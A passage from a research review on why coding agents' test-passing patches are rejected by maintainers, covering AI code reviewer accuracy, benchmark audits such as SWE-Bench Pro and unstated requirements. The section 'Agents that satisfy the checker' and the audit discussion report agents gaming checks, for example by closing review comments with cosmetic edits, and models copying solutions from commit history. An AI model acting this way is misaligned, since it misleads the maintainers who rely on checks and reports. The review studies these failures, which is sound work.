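When the judge discarded a patch, it was right 87% of the time (72 of 83), but a judge that discarded every patch would have been right 77% of the time. Meta wanted the judge to keep low-quality patches from wasting engineers' time and losing their trust, but it caught only 39% of the unacceptable patches (72 of 187). Among the patches it kept, 29% were acceptable, up from 23% before the judge was applied.

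Between February and April 2025, the agent sent out 1,589 fixes, all of which had already passed the tests, the judge and CI. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, which is 31.5% of those reviewed and 25.5% of the total.

Some of the rest were not bad patches. Of 100 comments that Maddila and colleagues sampled, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed at random. Another 19 described partly correct patches that were useful as a starting point. Only 11 concerned cases where the agent lacked information about production, such as when it removed a flag that a live program still used. The researchers give no merge rate for patches that skipped the judge, so the judge's effect in everyday use is unknown.

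Meta added deterministic rules in response to several complaints. The system now confirms that a test fails reliably before the agent starts, and a new check rejects patches that mostly undo the change that broke the test.

### Precision and recall of AI reviewers

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right, and recall is the share of known problems that the reviewer finds. Both depend on the answer key. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses the issues that human reviewers flagged, and *OpenCodeReview* (2026) uses 1,505 reference comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) and Yang and colleagues use known bugs. CodeReviewBench counts a comment as right if the developer acted on it.

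| Source | Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-PRBench* | Best of eight models | | 31% |
| *OpenCodeReview* | Its own system, various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| *OpenCodeReview* | Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cubic | 75.5% | 46.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CodeRabbit | about 55% | 49.9% |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Best agents | | about 33% |
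| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | | 71.9% |

CodeRabbit's precision is calculated from its recall and its combined score. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), seven models had precision of 46% to 63% and recall of 34% to 63%.

Measuring a review tool's precision against a list of human comments usually underestimates it, because the list is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues had experts list 136 issues in 50 pull requests. The list lacked 41 concerns that at least three of the 20 AI tools raised independently, and six of the listed issues were not found by any tool. Counting the comments developers act on avoids relying on an incomplete list, but a developer may ignore a good suggestion or accept a trivial one. Experts who read 150 of the tools' comments judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Martian, the company behind the benchmark, worked on it with employees of two firms whose review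 tools it ranks.

Model age explains some of the spread. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best recall rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July. Counting only its five most serious comments, Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and with Opus 5 they would have caught 82.1%. Detection rates for security flaws vary similarly. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of 265 known vulnerabilities, and all eight missed 23.

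These high figures cover only bugs, because Yang and colleagues filtered out comments about style, naming, tests and refactoring, which excluded many of the unwritten requirements. Human reviewers were considerably better than agents at catching bugs that affect maintainability. Agents also did up to 25.5% worse on one company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff and more depended on knowledge of the project. Spotting violations of local conventions takes the same knowledge, so agents' recall for them is probably lower still.

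### The cost of false alarms

When most patches are correct, even a low false alarm rate can make most rejections mistakes. Haiku 5.5 at medium effort rejected 20% of correct patches and 36% of wrong ones. If 17 of 100 patches are wrong, it will reject about 6 of those and 17 of the 83 correct ones, so almost three quarters of its rejections will be mistakes. For Opus 5.5 at high effort, about a third of rejections will be mistakes.

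Long rubrics make this worse. If a judge checks 20 criteria and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a good patch on each, it will raise at least one false objection to about a third of good patches. That is harmless if the objections are suggestions, but not if each one blocks the merge.

False alarms also use up the time that automatic review was supposed to save. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Teams with the most pull requests may be most likely to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit.

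### Agents that satisfy the checker

An agent that revises its patch until a checker stops flagging it may pass the check without fixing the problem. The version of `parse_date` that accepts `fmt` but ignores it is an example.

A change can also appear to resolve a review comment without fixing the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function, `parse_quantity`, that should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. If the programmer only reformats the line, GitHub may mark the comment as outdated. If the programmer then makes the function reject negative numbers, a test using −3 passes, but the function still accepts zero. Even after a fault is repaired, a later change to a helper function can bring it back.

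Alenezi built artificial revision histories around 441 such concerns. A rule that counted a comment as resolved when the line changed was wrong for 72.9% of the versions that still had the problem. Rerunning tests whenever relevant code changed reduced this to 11% and caught 80.4% of the faults that came back. Real projects will have different rates, but an agent rewarded for closing comments would have a strong incentive to exploit the first rule by changing lines without fixing the problem.

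Using similar models to write and review a patch adds another risk, because both may overlook the same problems. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey. A project can reduce the risk by using a review model from a different company, hiding some checks from the agent, and having a maintainer read a random sample of the patches that pass.

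### The best score a checker can reach

Human reviewers disagree, so no checker can match all of them. Suppose a share *p* of a project's maintainers would accept a particular patch. The best a checker can do is predict the majority view, which matches a randomly chosen maintainer with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. Two randomly chosen maintainers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If pairs of maintainers agree on an average share *A* of patches, it follows that the best possible checker will match a single maintainer's verdicts at a rate between

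*A* and (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

If maintainers agree on 80% of patches, the limit is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if they are unanimous on some patches and evenly split on the rest, and 89% if they split in the same proportion on every patch.

Hirao and colleagues found opposing scores on 15% to 37% of patch revisions. If two maintainers disagreed that often, a checker could agree with a maintainer at most 85% to 92% of the time at the lower disagreement rate, and 63% to 75% at the higher one, unless it learned the habits of the particular maintainer grading it. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of golden patches, so a checker that approved all of them would have disagreed with the maintainers about a third of the time.

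Individual reviewers are inconsistent too. Cate found 65 cases in which a reviewer objected to a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. Only half of the 12 reviewers ever raised the team's most frequently cited architecture rule. Since 92% of the pull requests had exactly one human reviewer, whether an author had to follow that rule depended partly on who that reviewer was.

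This limit applies to agreement with people's verdicts, not to facts such as whether `parse_date` still follows `fmt`. A checker can also be more useful than its agreement score suggests. Opus 5, for example, found bugs the original reviewers had missed. For matters of judgement, a project can raise the limit if its maintainers settle their differences before they automate anything. Few organisations seem to have done so. In the survey Kerner describes, 14% of respondents said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

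## What the gap shows about incomplete specifications

A checker can apply a requirement only after somebody has stated it or given examples of it. Some of the requirements that agents miss were available before they started work, and others did not exist until a reviewer read the patch, so no single remedy suits both kinds.

### The gap in formal terms

The specification for a task consists of the issue, the tests and the repository. It is complete if these determine, for every possible patch, whether a given maintainer would merge it. It is incomplete if two patches fit all three equally well but the maintainer would merge only one.

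A gap between *T* and *M* does not prove that the specification is incomplete. Patch A and Patch B both belong to *T*, and only Patch A belongs to *M*. But a careful reader could have told them apart, because the library contains `trim` and its layout arguments are named `fmt`. The specification is incomplete on whether a fix for `parse_time` belongs in the same patch, because nothing in the library answers that question.

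Maintainers who review passing patches care about the share of *T* that also belongs to *M*. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, one for each of 100 issues:

| | One attempt per issue | Retry until the tests pass | Retry, with tests that catch every defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the tests | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass, but have a functional defect | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Pass and work, but breach an unwritten requirement | 24 | 40 | 50 |
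| Mergeable | 24 | 40 | 50 |
| Mergeable share of passing patches | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Retrying produces more mergeable patches, but a maintainer would still want to merge only 40% of those that pass. All patches in *T* get the same result from the tests, so selecting by tests alone amounts to drawing from *T* at random. Perfect tests of behaviour would raise this share only to 50%.

The share of passing patches that are mergeable can also fall. Suppose a developer trains the agent until all 100 patches pass, and it learns to do this mainly by adding code that catches every possible error. If only 8 of the 40 newly passing patches are mergeable, the share drops to 32%. The share would rise if whatever helps a model pass tests also made its patches tidier, but SWE-Shield found only a very weak link between the two.

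### Contracts have the same problem

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers set for AI systems with contracts between people. A complete contract would cover every circumstance, but economists have long recognised that people can rarely write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

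Several of the reasons they give also apply to software issues:

- **People cannot foresee everything.** Django's developers did not expect `distinct()` to fail on columns that a database cannot compare.
- **Writing terms takes effort.** Nobody would list every helper in a library to get a one-line fix.
- **Some terms are hard to verify.** A test cannot establish that a name is descriptive.
- **The parties expect to settle details later.** An issue can be short because code review will follow.

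The last reason is a problem for benchmarks built from past issues, because they include the short request but omit the review that was supposed to complete it.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they also observe implied terms. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI safety, a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention vases, because they could lose money, their reputation or their job for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out what a particular community would object to, which they distinguish from learning one person's preferences. They don't propose a fixed list of norms, because norms vary too much between communities. A software project is a comparatively easy place to try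 this approach, since its community is small and many of its past objections are on record.

A result from economics is that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only one, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Rewarding a coding agent only for passing tests carries a similar risk. Adding other rewards because they are easy to calculate can also cause this problem. An agent rewarded for short patches, for example, might leave out the documentation.

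### Four kinds of missing requirement

The requirements that agents miss fall into four classes:

| Where the requirement is | Example from the date library | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated elsewhere, but ignored | The contributor guide asks for a regression test | Check the rule automatically and tell the agent when it breaks it |
| Inferable from the repository | Other functions use `trim` | Have the agent study the code and its history, and reward it for following them |
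| Known only to the maintainers | The next release will replace `trim` | Ask, or have the maintainers write it down |
| Not formed until someone reviews the patch | On seeing the fix, the maintainer decides that all input should be trimmed in one place | Show a draft early and allow revision |

When a rule is stated elsewhere, the specification already contains it and the agent has failed to use it. Adding more text helps little, because agents break many constraints even when their instructions include them. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a correction after the patch was finished worked much better.

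METR's reasons for rejection do not separate these four classes, so its results cannot show which is the largest.

### Inferring preferences from what already exists

The case for inferring requirements from a repository has a close parallel in robotics. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though she has been walking around the room, so she probably cares about it.

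Their algorithm considers different things Alice might value, simulates how she would have acted in each case, and picks the values that make the room's present state most likely:

θ* = argmax<sub>θ</sub> *p*(*s*₀ | θ)

Here θ is a set of weights on features such as broken vases, and *s*₀ is the state of the room when the robot finds it. The probability *p*(*s*₀ | θ) is a sum over all the sequences of actions Alice could have taken to produce that state. The same reasoning works for code. If forty functions call `trim` and none calls Python's own `strip`, the maintainers probably care which one a contributor uses.

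Shah and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that penalises any change to the room. That rule protected the vase, but it failed when a toy train needed a new battery, because it counted using up a battery as damage. A cap on changed lines has the same weakness, since it discourages a useful fix to `parse_time` as well as a needless rewrite.

However, existing arrangements can be ambiguous. In the train example, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the algorithm could hardly distinguish a wish for a working train from a dislike of batteries. Similarly, a library may have no type declarations because its maintainers dislike them, or because nobody has had time to add them.

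In another test, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. Similarly, a library that has never handled time zones contains little evidence of how its maintainers would want them handled.

These experiments used tiny simulated worlds whose rules the algorithm knew. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated robots. Their algorithm could reproduce a skill after seeing a single state from it. A coding agent can see more than one state, because version control keeps the earlier ones, often with the reason for each change.

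### What only the maintainers know

Some requirements appear nowhere in the repository. Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", and philosophers call such knowledge tacit. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes several kinds, including relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if they made the effort, and somatic tacit knowledge, which lets the body do things the person cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle.

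A plan to replace `trim` in the next release is relational. A maintainer can put it in a context file or answer a question about it, and the only obstacle is the time this takes.

A maintainer's sense that a function is too complicated is harder to convey. They may be sure of their judgment but unable to state a rule that would match it on the next function. Examples of accepted and rejected patches may work better than instructions, but Meta's model judge had twenty examples and still missed most of the unacceptable patches.

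### Requirements that form during review

A maintainer may not form a requirement until a patch brings it to mind. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports something similar from a test of a tool for evaluating language model output. Nine industry practitioners graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets, and the tool used their grades to choose automatic checks.

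The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades.

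Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on what the model produced. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover the mistakes their students make.

Nine people doing an unfamiliar task are weak evidence about maintainers, who have often spent years on one project and should have firmer views. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but suggests they may have been reacting to quirks of those outputs. A reviewer who invents a rule because of one odd patch may not apply it to the next.

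In real projects, requirements can form during review. The scikit-learn maintainers, for example, decided to retire an ignored setting, with a warning to users, while they were reviewing a fix for it. No agent could have learned of that decision beforehand, because nobody had made it yet. Only another round of review can address such requirements, and that round would take less work with a short draft or a plan.

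### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

A benchmark that gives an agent one attempt should not penalise it for requirements it could not have known. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports how often SWE-Bench Pro penalises agents in this way. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, based on the prompts, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. In the agent-assisted review, 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers' judgements matched the fault categories from the agent-assisted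 review in 74% of cases.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt does not give | Good patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | Good patches fail |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Good patches fail |
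| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of what the prompt asks for | Incomplete patches pass |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose prompt called for a single space while the hidden test expected two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

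The pipeline identified low-coverage tests as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Another 23% to 25% of the benchmark has faults that tend to make good patches fail. If those faults always made good patches fail, a model that followed every prompt correctly would score about 76%, but the best models reached 80.3%. So some of the faulty tasks must have accepted good patches, or some models must have known or guessed what the tests required. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied the solution from a project's commit history.

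The tests may also be more lenient than these figures suggest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post on an AI-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, names lenient tests as the most common problem. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write new tests based on each prompt and kept only those the reference solution passed. Of 751 patches that had passed SWE-Bench Pro's own tests, 29.2% failed at least one valid new test. One task asked for a database column to store the locations of album artwork. The official test checked only that the program found the image files, so a patch that never created the column passed.

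Yao and colleagues also found that most such gaps are hard to see before someone writes a faulty patch. On three other benchmarks, tests that an agent wrote after reading only the task materials caught 13.4% of the patches that a full audit had rejected. Adding tests based on up to three audits of actual patches per task raised this to 72.4%, though the combined tests also rejected many patches that the full audit had accepted. The comparison still suggests that anyone writing a rubric in advance, even for requirements stated in the prompt, will overlook much that a real patch would reveal.

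### What an agent can fairly be expected to infer

OpenAI objects to tests that enforce requirements nobody could infer. Cognition wants agents to satisfy the constraints and preferences that a request implies, and even to allow for "the user's blind spots". These positions are compatible in principle, and the dispute is over individual requirements. OpenAI's investigators tried to distinguish true underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code and conventions resolve, and Cognition's thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent can infer from the instructions and the code.

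Yao and colleagues decide whether to count an unstated requirement against a patch by checking how many models skip it. A model skips a requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail a test for that requirement. If more than half of the models skip it, they call the requirement ambiguous and do not count it against any patch.

This rule works well for one task in Textual, a Python library for building terminal programs. The task introduces a setting called `is_following_end`, which could mean that the user is looking at the newest text, or that the program will also scroll automatically as more arrives. All 30 audited patches used the first meaning, while the reference solution used the second. The prompt fits either meaning, so failing those patches would be unfair.

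But models may skip a requirement for other reasons. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may recognise a requirement and ignore it because its training did not reward untested behaviour. In *Needle in the Repo*, none of the 23 configurations reused the existing code for checking search filters. Yao and colleagues' rule is most lenient towards failings that models share, so it would excuse all 23, even though the code was there to find.

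It would be better to ask whoever writes the criterion to name a file, commit or document, available before the fix, from which a competent newcomer could work out the requirement. By that standard, an agent should use `trim` but not have to guess the wording of a warning that the maintainers agreed on later. It should also notice that `parse_time` has the same bug, since the code shows it. It is still unclear whether the same patch should fix that bug, so a fair rubric would accept either a fix or a note in the description.

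### Agents outside software

Requests for other kinds of work also leave constraints unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks in a simulated iPhone. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implies that the agent should spare active projects and files without a backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The score is low partly because the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. At least one leading model also succeeded at each task, so the requirements were possible to infer. A common mistake was to act without looking for relevant information, such as a calendar entry.

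These tasks also have an equivalent of passing tests. A program can easily confirm that the agent freed enough space, but not that nobody will miss the deleted files. If developers train an agent only to free space, it has no reason to look for backups.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied instructions for operating live software systems, using 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. When it was unclear which system an instruction referred to, agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that an action could have wide effects only weakly influenced what they did.

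Such work may lack a written history. A phone's settings may suggest what its owner wants, but they rarely come with years of discussion explaining why. Requirements are therefore harder to infer, and asking is often the only way to find out. Some other fields do keep good records. Law firms, for example, keep successive drafts of a contract.

There may also be no reviewer. A patch is a proposal, so a maintainer can discover a new requirement and send the patch back before any user is affected. An agent that deletes a file or sends an email gives nobody that chance. Developers can restore that chance for some actions by having the agent prepare a draft, list the files it plans to delete, or try the change on a copy. These steps matter most for requirements that people recognise only when they see the result.

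*AM-Bench* (2026) presents each of 48 practical tasks in seven versions, one with full instructions and six with something left out, and evaluates all seven against the same intended result. A similar experiment with code review could withhold one kind of requirement at a time to find out which missing information does the most harm.

### Whether stronger models will infer the rest

One objection is that better models will close the gap by working out what maintainers want. This may well be right for rules stated elsewhere and requirements visible in the repository, since a more capable agent should find and use more of that information.

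Progress may depend on what developers train for, though. On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tasks, GPT-5 scored 44.9%, its successor GPT-5.1 scored 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored 33.7%. All three models are now old, but the results show that a newer model can be worse at inferring what a user wants.

Better inference cannot recover information the agent can't access. If half of otherwise identical projects want `parse_time` fixed in the same patch and half don't, no model can guess correctly more than half the time. A patch that depends on several guesses will often fail even if each guess is fairly likely to be right, for the same reason that a long list of blockers lowers FrontierCode scores.

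Knowledge of many other projects will improve those guesses, and a stronger model may better recognise which choices it needs to ask about. But asking only helps if someone can answer, and even the maintainer can't answer questions about a requirement that hasn't formed yet. Shankar and colleagues similarly conclude that a better model alone would not have removed the mismatch they saw, because participants had not expressed some of their criteria.

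### Whether the requirements will lapse when AI maintains the code

A second objection is that conventions exist for human readers, so they will stop mattering once agents do the maintenance. This is plausible for some conventions. An agent can read an awkwardly laid out file without much trouble, and it may make no difference to the agent whether a setting is documented as `bool` or `boolean`.

Many of the other requirements protect users. Removing the `fmt` argument from `parse_date` breaks the accounting program no matter who maintains the library. The harm from hidden errors, missing regression tests and a second copy of a bug doesn't depend on the maintainer either.

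Rules about structure help whoever changes the code next, including agents. An agent that corrects `trim` must also find and correct `_remove_spaces`, and an agent searching 100 kernel patches for a fault benefits if each patch does only one thing. In *Needle in the Repo*, models did much worse when they had to build on their own earlier code. This does not prove that untidy code was the cause, because a series of changes also offers more chances to fail. A more direct test would use agents to repeat the experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, in which a badly structured system slowed programmers down.

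People may also want to understand code that they no longer write. Cognition cites this and long-term maintenance as reasons to follow conventions. Fedora holds contributors accountable for whatever their tools produce, and contributors will find it hard to answer for code they cannot follow. If a project gave up all human oversight, it could drop the rules that serve only human readers. The agents might then need their own conventions, which new agents would also have to learn.
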